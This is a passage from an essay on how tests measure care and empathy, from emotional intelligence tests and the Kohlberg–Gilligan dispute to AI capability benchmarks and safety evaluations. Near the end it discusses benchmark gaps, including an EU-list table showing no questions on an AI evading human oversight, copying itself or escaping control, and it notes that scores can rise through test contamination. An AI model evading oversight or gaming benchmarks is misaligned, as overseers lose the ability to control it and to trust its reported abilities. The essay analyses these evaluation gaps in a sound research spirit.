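Interest returned in the 1990s under the name of emotional intelligence. Many of the new tests are questionnaires on which people rate themselves, but someone with little insight into other people may not realize they lack it. On ability tests, people solve problems instead. The best known is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, published in 2002. Test-takers judge the emotions in faces and pictures, say which moods would help with a task, work out how feelings change, and rate ways of handling emotional situations.

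Test builders had to decide what counts as a right answer. One of their methods, consensus scoring, gives each answer a credit equal to the share of a large reference group that chose it. Suppose that 70 per cent of the group thinks a man's face in a photograph mainly shows sadness, 20 per cent sees guilt and 10 per cent sees anger. Answering "sadness" then earns 0.70 and answering "guilt" earns 0.20. If the man actually felt guilty, people who recognised his guilt score lower than people who mistook it for sadness.

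A vocabulary test can include a word that only one person in fifty knows, but a test scored by consensus can't include an equally hard question, because an answer that few people give never counts as the best one. Critics have therefore argued that consensus scoring can identify people who misread ordinary signals but can't distinguish a good reader of emotions from an exceptional one, and that it may reward conformity.

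The builders also scored the test against the answers of 21 researchers who studied emotion. This ranks people almost identically to scoring against the public's answers, with correlations above 0.9. The agreement could mean that the public and the experts are both right, or that they share the same assumptions. Some later tests take their answers from a theory about which events cause which emotions, so they depend on the theory being correct. Builders of empathy tests for AI have to choose among the same methods.

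These tests predict some outcomes. In 2020, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues combined results from more than 42,000 students and estimated a correlation of 0.24 between ability tests of emotional intelligence and academic performance. The tests explained 1.7 per cent of the differences in performance beyond what intelligence and personality explained. In a 2010 review of studies of job performance, Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman found that ability tests added very little overall, but did better in jobs with a lot of emotional labour, where workers have to manage the feelings they show to others. An average over all occupations can therefore hide jobs, such as nursing, where such a test would be useful.

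### Kohlberg's stages

Psychologists came to measure care through research on moral development. Lawrence Kohlberg of Harvard gave people moral dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. The most famous asks whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that he cannot afford and that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg arranged the reasons people gave in six stages. Raters scored these reasons, so people could reach a high stage whichever choice they made.

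| Stage | What makes an action right |
|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair exchanges |
| 3 | Pleasing or helping others and having their approval |
| 4 | Doing one's duty and upholding the law and social order |
| 5 | Respecting basic rights and standards that society has agreed on |
| 6 | Following universal ethical principles that one has chosen for oneself |

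To get a single number, the scorer multiplied each stage's number by the percentage of a person's answers at that stage and added up the results. Someone with half her answers at stage 3 and half at stage 4 scored 350 on a scale from 100 to 500. If she justified more of her answers by duty and fewer by the needs of the people involved, her score went up.

Kohlberg based his stages of moral development on a long-running study of boys and men. In 1969 he and a colleague reported that women typically reasoned at stage 3 and men at stage 4. The men in that comparison had jobs and the women were their wives, so EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan* suggests that their different lives explain the result.

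### Gilligan's criticism

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, thought the scale itself was at fault. *In a Different Voice* (Gilligan, 1985), an essay first published in 1977, pointed out that people had long praised women for their care for others and sensitivity to others' needs, yet these same traits now marked women as "deficient in moral development". Psychologists had studied men, taken their path as the normal one and concluded that women had stopped partway along it.

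She interviewed 29 women who were deciding whether to have an abortion and described another path. A woman first looks after herself to survive. She then comes to see goodness as sacrificing herself for others, partly to win their acceptance. Finally, she includes herself among the people she must not hurt and regards care as an obligation that holds for everyone.

Two eleven-year-olds, Amy and Jake, became the best-known example. Jake treated the Heinz dilemma as "sort of like a math problem with humans", in which a life outweighs property. Amy looked for a solution that would preserve the relationships between Heinz, his wife and the druggist, and she received a lower score. At fifteen, both used justice and care in their answers. Gilligan reports that Amy's score rose a full stage for reasoning about justice, but Jake got no extra credit for reasoning about care. Her account appears in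 a reply to her critics, which Larrabee (1993) reprinted in *An Ethic of Care* with the main papers of the dispute.

In the interview *Revisiting “In a Different Voice”* (2018), Gilligan also recalls young men in Kohlberg's course at Harvard who faced the Vietnam draft and were worried about their relationships as well as their principles. She says they kept quiet in class because they knew that if they talked about relationships, they would "sound like women" and be placed at a lower stage. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a scoring scheme can influence what people say as well as how others rate it.

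### Counting the sex differences

If the scale was biased against women, one might expect women to score lower. In 1984 the psychologist Lawrence Walker collected the studies that had used Kohlberg's interview with both sexes. They covered 108 separate samples, from five-year-olds to people over 65. Walker found that men or boys clearly scored higher in only eight of them. Among children, the few differences favoured girls.

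He then pooled the results by converting the probability from each study into a standard score, adding the scores and dividing by the square root of their number. The combined score was 0.73, and a score at least that far in men's favour would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time. Where a study reported no difference and gave no figures, he assumed that the sexes were equal, which pulled the combined score towards zero. His method tested whether the sexes differed but did not estimate by how much.

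Several studies in which men scored higher had compared employed men with housewives. In one of them, almost all the men had careers in business, management or the professions, and only 6 per cent of the women had jobs.

Diana Baumrind, whose data Walker had used, objected that he had diluted the adult results with studies of children, among whom nobody expected boys to score higher. She reanalysed her own sample of 303 well-educated parents. She found no sign that women were stuck at stage 3, but 65 per cent of the fathers and only 51 per cent of the mothers typically reasoned at stage 5 or 6. The overall difference disappeared when she controlled for education. Among parents with two years of college or less, the mothers scored higher.

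Walker concluded from such results that schooling, not sex, explained the gap. Baumrind answered that adjusting for education hides the problem if the scale rewards a style of argument that people learn at university. Her objection has some force, because people shouldn't need a degree to score well on a scale of moral maturity. But it suggests that the scale favours the highly educated more than it favours men.

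Gilligan replied that Walker had missed her point, which was that women and men tend to frame moral problems differently. Two people can reach the same stage even if one thinks first about rights and the other about who will get hurt. Gilligan had written in her 1982 book that a theme, not gender, defined the "different voice". This was a narrower claim than the one in her essay, where she had accepted that women mostly scored at stage 3.

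Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde tested the narrower claim in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), which combined studies of how much people reasoned in terms of care or justice. *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*, Hyde's 2005 review, lists 160 reports on care and 95 on justice. The measure was *d*, the difference between men's and women's average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within each sex. Women scored 0.28 higher on care, and men 0.19 higher on justice.

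Both differences are small by the usual convention. At a *d* of 0.20, the two sexes' distributions overlap by 85 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.28 means that about 61 per cent of women use care reasoning more than the average man does; if there were no difference, it would be 50 per cent. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), a later review of 19 studies, found a similar difference of 0.25 in women's favour in how readily people notice that a situation raises a moral issue. The differences Gilligan described are probably real, but they are much too small to support the idea that men and women have separate moralities.

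### What survives of the criticism

A scale can undervalue care even if men and women reason about it equally often. Jake, for example, got no credit for his reasoning about care. If both sexes lose the same number of points this way, comparing their averages will not reveal it. Walker's review therefore answers the charge that women scored lower, but it does not show that the stages are in the right order.

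There is direct evidence that older versions of Kohlberg's scale scored answers about care too low. His team revised the scoring manual several times, and his colleague Anne Colby said the changes should stop raters from underestimating women who talked about relationships, love and caring. Constance Holstein rescored interviews from her own study under the newer rules. The men's most common stage was 4 under both versions, but the women's rose from 3 to 4 for the same answers. Scores from the original and revised manuals correlated at only 0.39, so a person's moral maturity score depended heavily on which edition the rater used.

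In a passage that Baumrind quotes, Kohlberg and his colleagues explained why they put justice at the top. It suited their view of morality as universal and their wish for a rational approach to it. They also called it "the most structural feature of moral judgment", since equality and reciprocity resemble operations in logic. Few tests come with such a statement of their developer's priorities. These reasons combine a moral belief about what everyone could agree on with a scientific preference for a tidy structure, and they don't show contempt for care.

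Difficulty of scoring is a poor explanation for why these tests stayed marginal. Kohlberg's raters already scored long, open-ended interviews, and in the 1980s Gilligan's colleagues wrote rules for coding care and justice in the same kind of material. One of those colleagues used Aesop's fables with 60 boys and girls aged eleven and fifteen, and found that they could reason in both ways and explain which way gave the better solution.

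In Kohlberg's studies, people start using stage 4 reasons later in life than stage 3 reasons and seldom go back. His defenders can cite this to support his ranking, but a way of thinking can develop later without being morally better. They can also say that the scale was right to put stage 3 low, because people at that stage do what others approve of. Gilligan's own sequence similarly ranks self-sacrifice to gain acceptance below mature care. But stage 3 combined helping people with pleasing them, and no later stage was defined by care. A daughter who nurses her father against her whole family's wishes is not looking for approval, but she may not be appealing to rights or duties either.

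Gilligan's alternative had weaker evidence than Kohlberg's stages did. As Walker noted, she supported it with selected quotations and had not followed people over time to see whether they went through her sequence in order.

Both measured what people say about moral problems, which may differ from what they do. Catherine Greeno and Eleanor Maccoby, in a paper that Larrabee also reprinted, cite 16 studies in which people rated their own empathy. Women rated themselves higher than men did in all 16. When researchers secretly watched people who had a chance to help someone, women were generally no more likely to help than men. Most of the studies of helping involved strangers, though, and people do most of their caring for family and friends.

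### What Luo villagers count as intelligence

Kohlberg and the designers of the intelligence tests started from their own ideas of maturity and intelligence. For *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (2001), Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues instead began by asking Luo people in a Kenyan village what they meant by an intelligent child. The villagers mainly used four words. *Rieko* refers to knowledge and skill, *paro* to initiative, and *winjo* to understanding how to handle the problems of daily life. *Luoro* roughly means respect, including consideration for others, obedience and readiness to share.

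Teachers, adults in the village and other children then rated the children on these qualities. The ratings fell into two clusters, which the researchers called cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. The children also took standard ability tests, and the researchers collected their school marks in English and mathematics. Of the four qualities, only *rieko* correlated with the test scores and marks, and of the two clusters, only cognitive competence did.

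So a standard test in this village would have identified the children whom people considered knowledgeable, but a teacher would have learned almost nothing from it about which ones they considered respectful or considerate. In a case much like this one, Terman's rule for keeping an item would have removed the question about settling a quarrel. The finding also counts against his belief that a good measure of intelligence would cover social judgment.

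The study shows that the villagers' idea of intelligence was broader than what the tests measured. It does not show that the social ratings were accurate, since an adult may mistake a child's quietness for respect. *Luoro* also includes obedience, which many people would not count as a form of intelligence or care.

A related study in Kenya, described in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (Sternberg, 2002), tested a practical skill directly. It measured whether 85 children could identify herbal medicines and knew where they came from, what they treated and how much to give. Children in the area used this knowledge about once a week to treat themselves and other people. Scores on this test did not correlate with scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary. The researchers thought this was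 because most families expected their children to farm and so taught them local knowledge, while children who did well at school spent less time learning it.

Even the correct answer to a test question can depend on local ideas of good sense. Greenfield's *Historical Evolution of Intelligence* retells a story from research in Liberia in the 1960s. The researchers asked people to sort objects into groups and expected categories such as foods and tools. The participants instead grouped objects that are used together, and said that a wise man would do it that way. When the exasperated researchers asked how a fool would do it, the participants sorted the objects into four neat categories of five each.

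### The case for the narrow tests

Test builders had good reasons to concentrate on abstract ability. By 1920, as Thorndike reported, schools were using tests of it to grade pupils, employers were using them to hire and place workers, and the army had found it worthwhile to test its recruits. Later evidence supports their usefulness, at least in education. In a 2007 study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues found that general intelligence at eleven correlated 0.81 with overall exam performance at sixteen. No test of social or emotional intelligence predicts any important outcome nearly as well.

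The social tests also often failed by their own standards. The George Washington test was meant to measure something other than verbal ability, but it mostly measured verbal ability. Emotional intelligence tests have done better, though their developers still disagree about how to decide which answers are correct. A school or employer that could afford only one test would usually have learned more from a test of abstract intelligence, so it could have chosen that test regardless of how much it valued kindness.

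This defence is strongest when the criterion is exam results, because exams and intelligence tests test similar things. It is weaker for job performance, because work is less like a test. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of hiring research and put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.31, well below the 0.51 that psychologists had long cited. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers rate the answers on a fixed scale. These interviews measure job knowledge and verbal fluency as well as social skill, so the result does not prove that social skill matters more than intelligence. But like the seven-station interview that predicted how student nurses performed in practice, they put a trained person in front of the candidate, which Thorndike had thought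 a test of social intelligence would need.

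## Which skills and kinds of work AI capability benchmarks cover

Interviews with trained raters are slow and expensive, and AI researchers want to retest a system after every change. They therefore built their field around a cheaper method in which everyone works on the same data, a program marks the answers, and a public table ranks the results. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the history of this method through three episodes about twenty years apart.

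### From punched cards to leaderboards

Around 1960 several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punched cards. One method, which its inventors had reported as 78.4 per cent accurate, got only 19.6 per cent of these characters right. Other laboratories wanted the cards, and Highleyman offered to send copies for the cost of reproduction and shipping. He warned that a proper standard should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine". Researchers used his data as the standard anyway because it was available.

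The United States government later made the practice official. DARPA, the military's research agency, had funded AI with few conditions in the 1960s, then cut this funding in the 1970s when the results disappointed. When DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne required precisely defined tasks, shared data and numerical scores, and a separate agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the tests. Funders could now check progress without relying on researchers' own accounts. Some researchers disliked being told what to do and then tested repeatedly, but laboratories were soon scoring their own systems every hour and improving them in small steps.

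In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own. It released 100 million ratings to work with and ranked entries on a public leaderboard. About 40,000 teams formed. The winners reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, which Netflix never used because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering. By then Netflix was also streaming films and could see what people watched, so predicting star ratings had become less important to it than predicting what would keep them watching.

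Tests of language models have moved closer to paid work. OpenAI describes a progression from exam-style questions in dozens of subjects (MMLU) to fixing software bugs, then freelance programming jobs with real payouts, and then GDPval, its own test of professional work.

### How a benchmark becomes a training target

Developers run a benchmark, look at the tasks the model failed, change its training or instructions, and run the benchmark again. If a program can grade the answers, developers can also use it during training to reward the model for each correct answer. Abilities that a program can check are therefore easier to test and to train.

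*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows how graders' complaints direct the work of improving a model. Many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, so the researchers instructed it to turn its documents into images and check them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15 to 97 per cent. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and its win rate against human professionals rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers also let it fetch material from the web and had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. Graders' complaints about slides led to better slides, but nobody was grading how the model spoke to a worried client.

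Scores can also rise without any gain in ability. A model may exploit accidental patterns in the test data, or its training data may have included the questions. Orr and Kang mention a popular training dataset that turned out to contain examples from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Reiter describes a circular logic in which abilities without benchmarks look unimportant, which makes it harder to get support for building the benchmarks. Reiter works on AI for patients and has repeatedly seen language models write things that upset them. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was more sensitive to emotion, a journalist suggested to him that people found this less interesting because standard benchmarks could not assess it. Reiter had been "trying and failing to get support" to build benchmarks for such abilities.

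This is one researcher's experience, but it is direct testimony that a test was missing even though the person who wanted to build it thought the skill mattered. GPT-4.5 still improved at this skill, which is evidence against the claim that developers improve only what standard benchmarks measure. OpenAI may have had its own tests, or the improvement may have come from general training.

### What carries over from intelligence tests

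Terman's choice of test items determined what "intelligence" meant on his scale, and people who define human-level AI make a similar choice. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) examine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that rivals human intelligence. They argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that people use it both to describe behaviour and to praise it, so nobody can define it without deciding which behaviour deserves praise.

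OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition excludes looking after one's own child, although it includes the same work when a nanny is paid to do it. In 2023 two prominent researchers argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Other researchers thought AGI required arithmetic and logic. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that most benchmarks test one system working alone, although people use much of their intelligence in groups. Benchmark builders who assume that intelligence is individual have little reason to include disagreement or repair, which take at least two parties.

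Their argument shows that defining AGI involves choices about value. It doesn't show which values are right, or that builders of particular benchmarks had these definitions in mind.

Test users have also treated the test as if it were the ability. The psychologist Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". A century later, Google introduced its Gemini Ultra model and listed its capabilities under headings such as "math", "code" and "general". Grill notes in *Constructing Capabilities* that "general" meant the score on one benchmark, MMLU, where Gemini got 90 per cent and its OpenAI rival 86.4.

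MMLU has 1,763 questions in its law category and 303 in chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average over all the questions. A company could raise its model's "general" score by training it on law. The nursing exam's owners publish the reasons for their weights, but the weights in a simple average like this one depend on how many questions the builders happened to collect.

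Old tests are also hard to replace. Terman kept a new item only if it agreed with the existing scale. In AI, according to Orr and Kang, a team often picks a dataset because it is convenient, and if the team's model succeeds, later teams have to report a score on the same dataset to show that their own model is better. When researchers build an improved dataset, people usually use it alongside the old one.

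Intelligence tests and AI benchmarks differ most in what happens when they leave out a skill. A girl who was good at settling quarrels kept that skill even though Terman's intelligence scale gave her no credit for it, and the harm came from how schools and employers then treated her. AI developers use benchmarks to decide what to build next, so a skill that nobody tests may never develop. Unlike school psychologists, developers also have a stake in the results. Grill sees a conflict of interest because a few companies both sell AI systems and control much of the testing.

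Some researchers give AI systems tests designed for humans instead of writing new ones. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Their technical point concerns how psychologists connect an answer to a trait. A common model is

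X = α + λξ + ε

where X is the score on one item, ξ is the person's true level of the trait, α is the item's baseline, λ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and ε is noise. Psychologists estimate α and λ from a sample of people. They can compare two groups fairly only if members of both groups with the same ξ tend to score the same on the item, a condition called measurement invariance. Nobody can assume that it holds between people and language models.

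A personality questionnaire designed for people can give misleading results when used on an AI model. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and some statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on each ordinary item and 2 on each reversed one, which averages 3 if there are equal numbers of both. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would seem to have an ordinary human personality even though it gave the same answer every time. Anyone who wants to fill a gap in AI testing with a human test of empathy faces the same problem.

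A benchmark that reliably ranks models on programming gives no information about the skills its builders left out. This is true even if, as defenders of benchmarks usually reply, a benchmark doesn't need to measure a human trait to be useful. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models trained on the same data.

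### Matching 72,342 tasks to 1,016 occupations

The fullest count of what benchmark builders leave out comes from a March 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It covers 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks, and uses two lists from O\*NET, a government catalogue of 1,016 occupations. One list sorts the occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. The other contains 41 work activities that many jobs share, which the researchers call skills, in four groups: information input, mental processes, work output and "Interacting with Others".

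A language model, GPT-5, read each task and picked every matching entry, recorded as a path from the top of a list down to a detailed category. The researchers then calculated

coverage = different paths that the tasks reach ÷ all paths in the list

Together the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5 per cent) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4 per cent). Skill coverage is higher because a single task can involve several skills, and because some skills, such as getting information, are used in almost every job.

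To save money, the researchers mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added almost no coverage. They also shuffled the order of the sampled tasks 500 times, and the result hardly changed. The sampling therefore has little effect on the coverage figures, but it affects the measurement of effort. For example, one benchmark of 16,833 office tasks counts as 300, so the shares of effort describe the sample and not the full set of tasks.

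People also checked GPT-5's choices, but the study gives two different accounts of how. In the main text, two annotators looked at 90 examples, and agreement was 90.9 per cent for job families and 89.3 per cent for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92 and 93 per cent of the time. Many of the disputed tasks were vague, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing.

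The benchmarks covered 35 of O\*NET's 41 work activities, but few of their tasks involved other people. O\*NET puts 17 of the 41 activities under "Interacting with Others", including "Assisting and Caring for Others". Since only six activities were missing altogether, the benchmarks must have touched at least 11 of these 17. Yet Wang and colleagues report, in a chart without percentages, that the group as a whole received minimal attention, although it is part of most jobs. Only two of the 43 benchmarks, SOTOPIA and STSS, were specifically about social skill, and they supplied 340 of the 10,288 sampled tasks, or 3.3 per cent.

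Wang and colleagues say that the two activities that dominate the benchmarks, getting information and working with computers, account for less than 5 per cent of employment, but their separate figures, 3.1 and 2.4 per cent, add up to 5.5. These shares are weighted by importance and are not counts of people who do nothing else. The average share across the 41 activities would be about 2.4 per cent, so getting information is above average and working with computers is about average. The benchmarks are unbalanced because they favour these two activities so heavily over the other 39.

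The pattern for job families is similar. Computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6 per cent of American workers, received by far the most effort. Many tasks matched more than one family, so there were 19,179 matches in total. Management accounted for 1.4 per cent of them, architecture and engineering for 0.7 per cent, and law for 0.3 per cent. Personal care and service also received little effort, though the study gives no figure for it.

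### Testing the convenience explanation

Benchmarks neglect management work even though it is well paid and, by the study's estimate, 88 per cent digital. This neglect is the best evidence that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

The estimate is probably too high, because the researchers had another language model label every task in the catalogue only as digital or physical, and a task such as calming down two feuding colleagues fits neither label. But if much of a manager's work consists of such conversations, that work is also harder to score, which is consistent with the convenience explanation.

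Law is another case where coverage seems to depend on how easily answers can be marked. MMLU, which a program grades by comparing each answer with a key, has more than 1,700 law questions. Law is almost absent from agent benchmarks, which require a system to carry out a piece of work. Different people built these tests, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but AI researchers have clearly been willing to test legal knowledge when the answers were easy to mark.

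The example of management rules out only the simplest commercial motive, testing whatever work pays the highest wages. A company that sells programming tools, or wants AI to speed up its own research, has a business reason to test programming first. People who build benchmarks also tend to be programmers and know what a good program looks like. Both reasons would apply even if programs were hard to check, and the study can't distinguish their effects from that of convenience.

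The study is also weak evidence on whether builders undervalue care. Personal care is badly paid, hard to score and largely physical, so an agent that works only through a computer could not do most of it. Each of these would explain the gap even if builders did not dislike care. The researchers included two benchmarks of physical work but advise caution about their findings there. They left out tests that are not for agents, such as ratings of single replies or conversations, so their figures cannot show that nobody tests empathy. They also counted only tests of ability, not tests of the harm a system might do.

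### What the tests of paid work select

The designers of three recent benchmarks explained how they chose which work to test. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started from wages. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the work clients pay freelancers to do. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) objected in *JobBench* that such tests treat workers as costs to replace, and started from the work that workers would like to hand over.

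| Benchmark | What the builders selected | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, in sectors that each make up over 5% of US GDP | Manual work, communication between people, tasks that need a lot of unwritten know-how |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects, mainly from the platform Upwork | Work with clients, such as tutoring; teamwork, such as project management; physical work; results that take time to judge |
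| JobBench | Duties that workers said they would like AI to take over, in occupations with a large total wage bill | Duties that are not digital or that nobody can check objectively |

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals scored the AI's work by comparing it with a human's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of cases. By 2026, Li and colleagues had reported scores above 70 per cent.

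GDPval uses slow human judgment, but applies it to documents. A nurse who reviewed the health-care tasks praised them for requiring "careful attention to clinical accuracy and professional formatting". These skills matter when writing a patient's notes, but they don't involve contact with the patient. The conference version of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes the contents more narrowly, as "knowledge-work tasks".

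Almost every GDPval task also specifies what the worker should do. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to 42 per cent of their original length, because it struggled to work out what was wanted. Noticing what someone needs is the first of Tronto's four phases of care, but the standard version of the test gives the model that information.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 passed 16.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

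Mazeika and colleagues began with all 64 of Upwork's categories and ruled out 21 before collecting any projects. They excluded back-end development, the programming that runs behind a website, because evaluators could not easily judge it on the web page built for evaluation. The same rules excluded tutoring. This is good evidence for the convenience explanation, since AI researchers surely don't undervalue programming.

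JobBench's tasks come closest to reflecting what people want from AI. Li and colleagues used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their jobs. The researchers kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages and wrote 130 tasks for 35 of them. Reporters, for instance, most wanted help with checking facts against several sources, whereas GDPval required an edited article.

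Each JobBench task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into weighted chains. A model earns the points for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, and its score is the share of the available points it earns. The best system at publication, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 45.9 per cent. Every criterion must be objective enough that two graders could not reasonably disagree about it, so the criteria are much better suited to checking a spreadsheet total than to judging the tone of a letter to a bereaved customer.

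None of JobBench's ten job groups covers health care, social services or personal care. The rule about objective criteria may be one reason, and the survey could be another. Some nurses, for example, may want to hand over paperwork but keep their time at the bedside. If so, leaving bedside care out of the benchmark would respect the value they place on it, and a developer who added it for balance would be working against the people who do the job.

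The three teams started from different priorities but used nearly the same criteria to select work. Each kept work that one person could finish alone on a computer and hand over for inspection. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are so self-contained.

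### Does skill at coding carry over?

Defenders of the emphasis on programming say it is not narrow, because an agent that can code can write software to analyse a budget, build a presentation or search an archive. They therefore expect progress in coding to spread to other work. Wang and colleagues accept that this is possible, but add that coding tests miss much of what is specific to other fields.

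Some evidence suggests that progress in coding spreads to other kinds of work. Agents could handle more complicated tasks in design than in most other fields, although design received much less effort than programming. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index also suggest that progress spreads, since 230 of its 240 projects are private and developers could not have trained on them directly. But general improvements in the models, rather than progress in coding, could explain both results.

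JobBench allows a more direct comparison, because Li and colleagues tested both OpenAI's general GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialised for programming. The general model scored 34.3 and the coding version 26 in OpenAI's own agent software, and they scored 30.5 and 20.3 in a different program, OpenCode. If extra training in coding carried over strongly to office work, the coding version should have done at least as well.

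This comparison isn't conclusive either, because OpenAI may have changed more than the amount of coding practice. The coding version also scored lower on JobBench's computing tasks, which suggests a broader weakness on this kind of assignment. The results also show that some coding tools help with other kinds of work. The highest score on the benchmark came from a model running in Claude Code, which Anthropic made for programmers.

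All three tests of paid work exclude dealing with people, so none of this evidence shows whether coding helps a system do that. The closest evidence comes from records of agents at work that Wang and colleagues collected from the benchmarks in their study. The agents did best at self-contained thinking and producing finished work, and they struggled to coordinate with others, even on fairly simple tasks. But they also struggled to find information, which is one of the two skills that builders test most.

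## Which harms AI safety tests cover, and who decides

Unlike Wang and colleagues, other researchers have counted safety tests. They disagree about what is missing, mainly because each count covers a different collection of tests.

### What the inventories found

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations of systems that generate text, images or sound. It found few tests for anything but text, and none for several ethical and social risks. Most tests also examined a model by itself, without the setting in which people use it.

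Relational harm is easy to miss when tests judge each reply separately. A chatbot's replies to a lonely man may each be kind and sensible, and the only sign of trouble may be that he no longer answers his sister's calls.

All sixteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one leading developer has known since 2024 that tests for some social risks did not exist. If any of those tests are still missing, ignorance cannot fully explain why.

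Computing researchers who measured ethics also concentrated on a few subjects. *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) sorted 791 measures from 257 articles by 11 ethical principles. About 90 per cent of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and fairness alone accounted for 46 per cent. The remaining tenth covered the other seven principles, including dignity, solidarity and doing good.

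Most fairness measures (87.5 per cent) assess the model or its output, which a researcher can often do with a dataset and a formula. Every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy assesses how people interact with the system. Convenience may explain part of the imbalance, but many researchers also think discrimination is an especially serious wrong, which would produce the same pattern.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for risks that the builder defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts, and 166 score models mainly or entirely by the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish mild harm from severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the line. Severity may still have influenced which risks builders chose to test, since a benchmark for a grave danger can also mark every answer pass or fail.

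### 194,955 questions and a European list of dangers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could affect the whole EU. A Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies for these developers to examine. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well public benchmarks cover that list.

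The researchers read the documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report test results and chose five benchmarks from them, including MMLU and the social-bias test BBQ. They added a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. A language model then labelled each of the 194,955 questions with any entries on the list that the question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's chance-corrected agreement with human experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement.

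| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating something false as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Ability to help with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
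| Doing AI research on its own | 0 |

On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions were about hallucination, though some questions count under more than one heading. The average weights each benchmark equally, so the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, count as much as the 115,700 from MMLU.

The gaps in these benchmarks are not limited to social matters. The benchmarks contain more than 56,000 questions on bias, which is a social harm, but none on three of the abilities that would matter most for an AI system escaping human control. Almost all of the bias questions come from one team's benchmark, BBQ.

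The hallucination count is inflated because Prandi and colleagues counted wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations, although a student can get a chemistry question wrong without making anything up. Most of the count comes from MMLU's exam questions.

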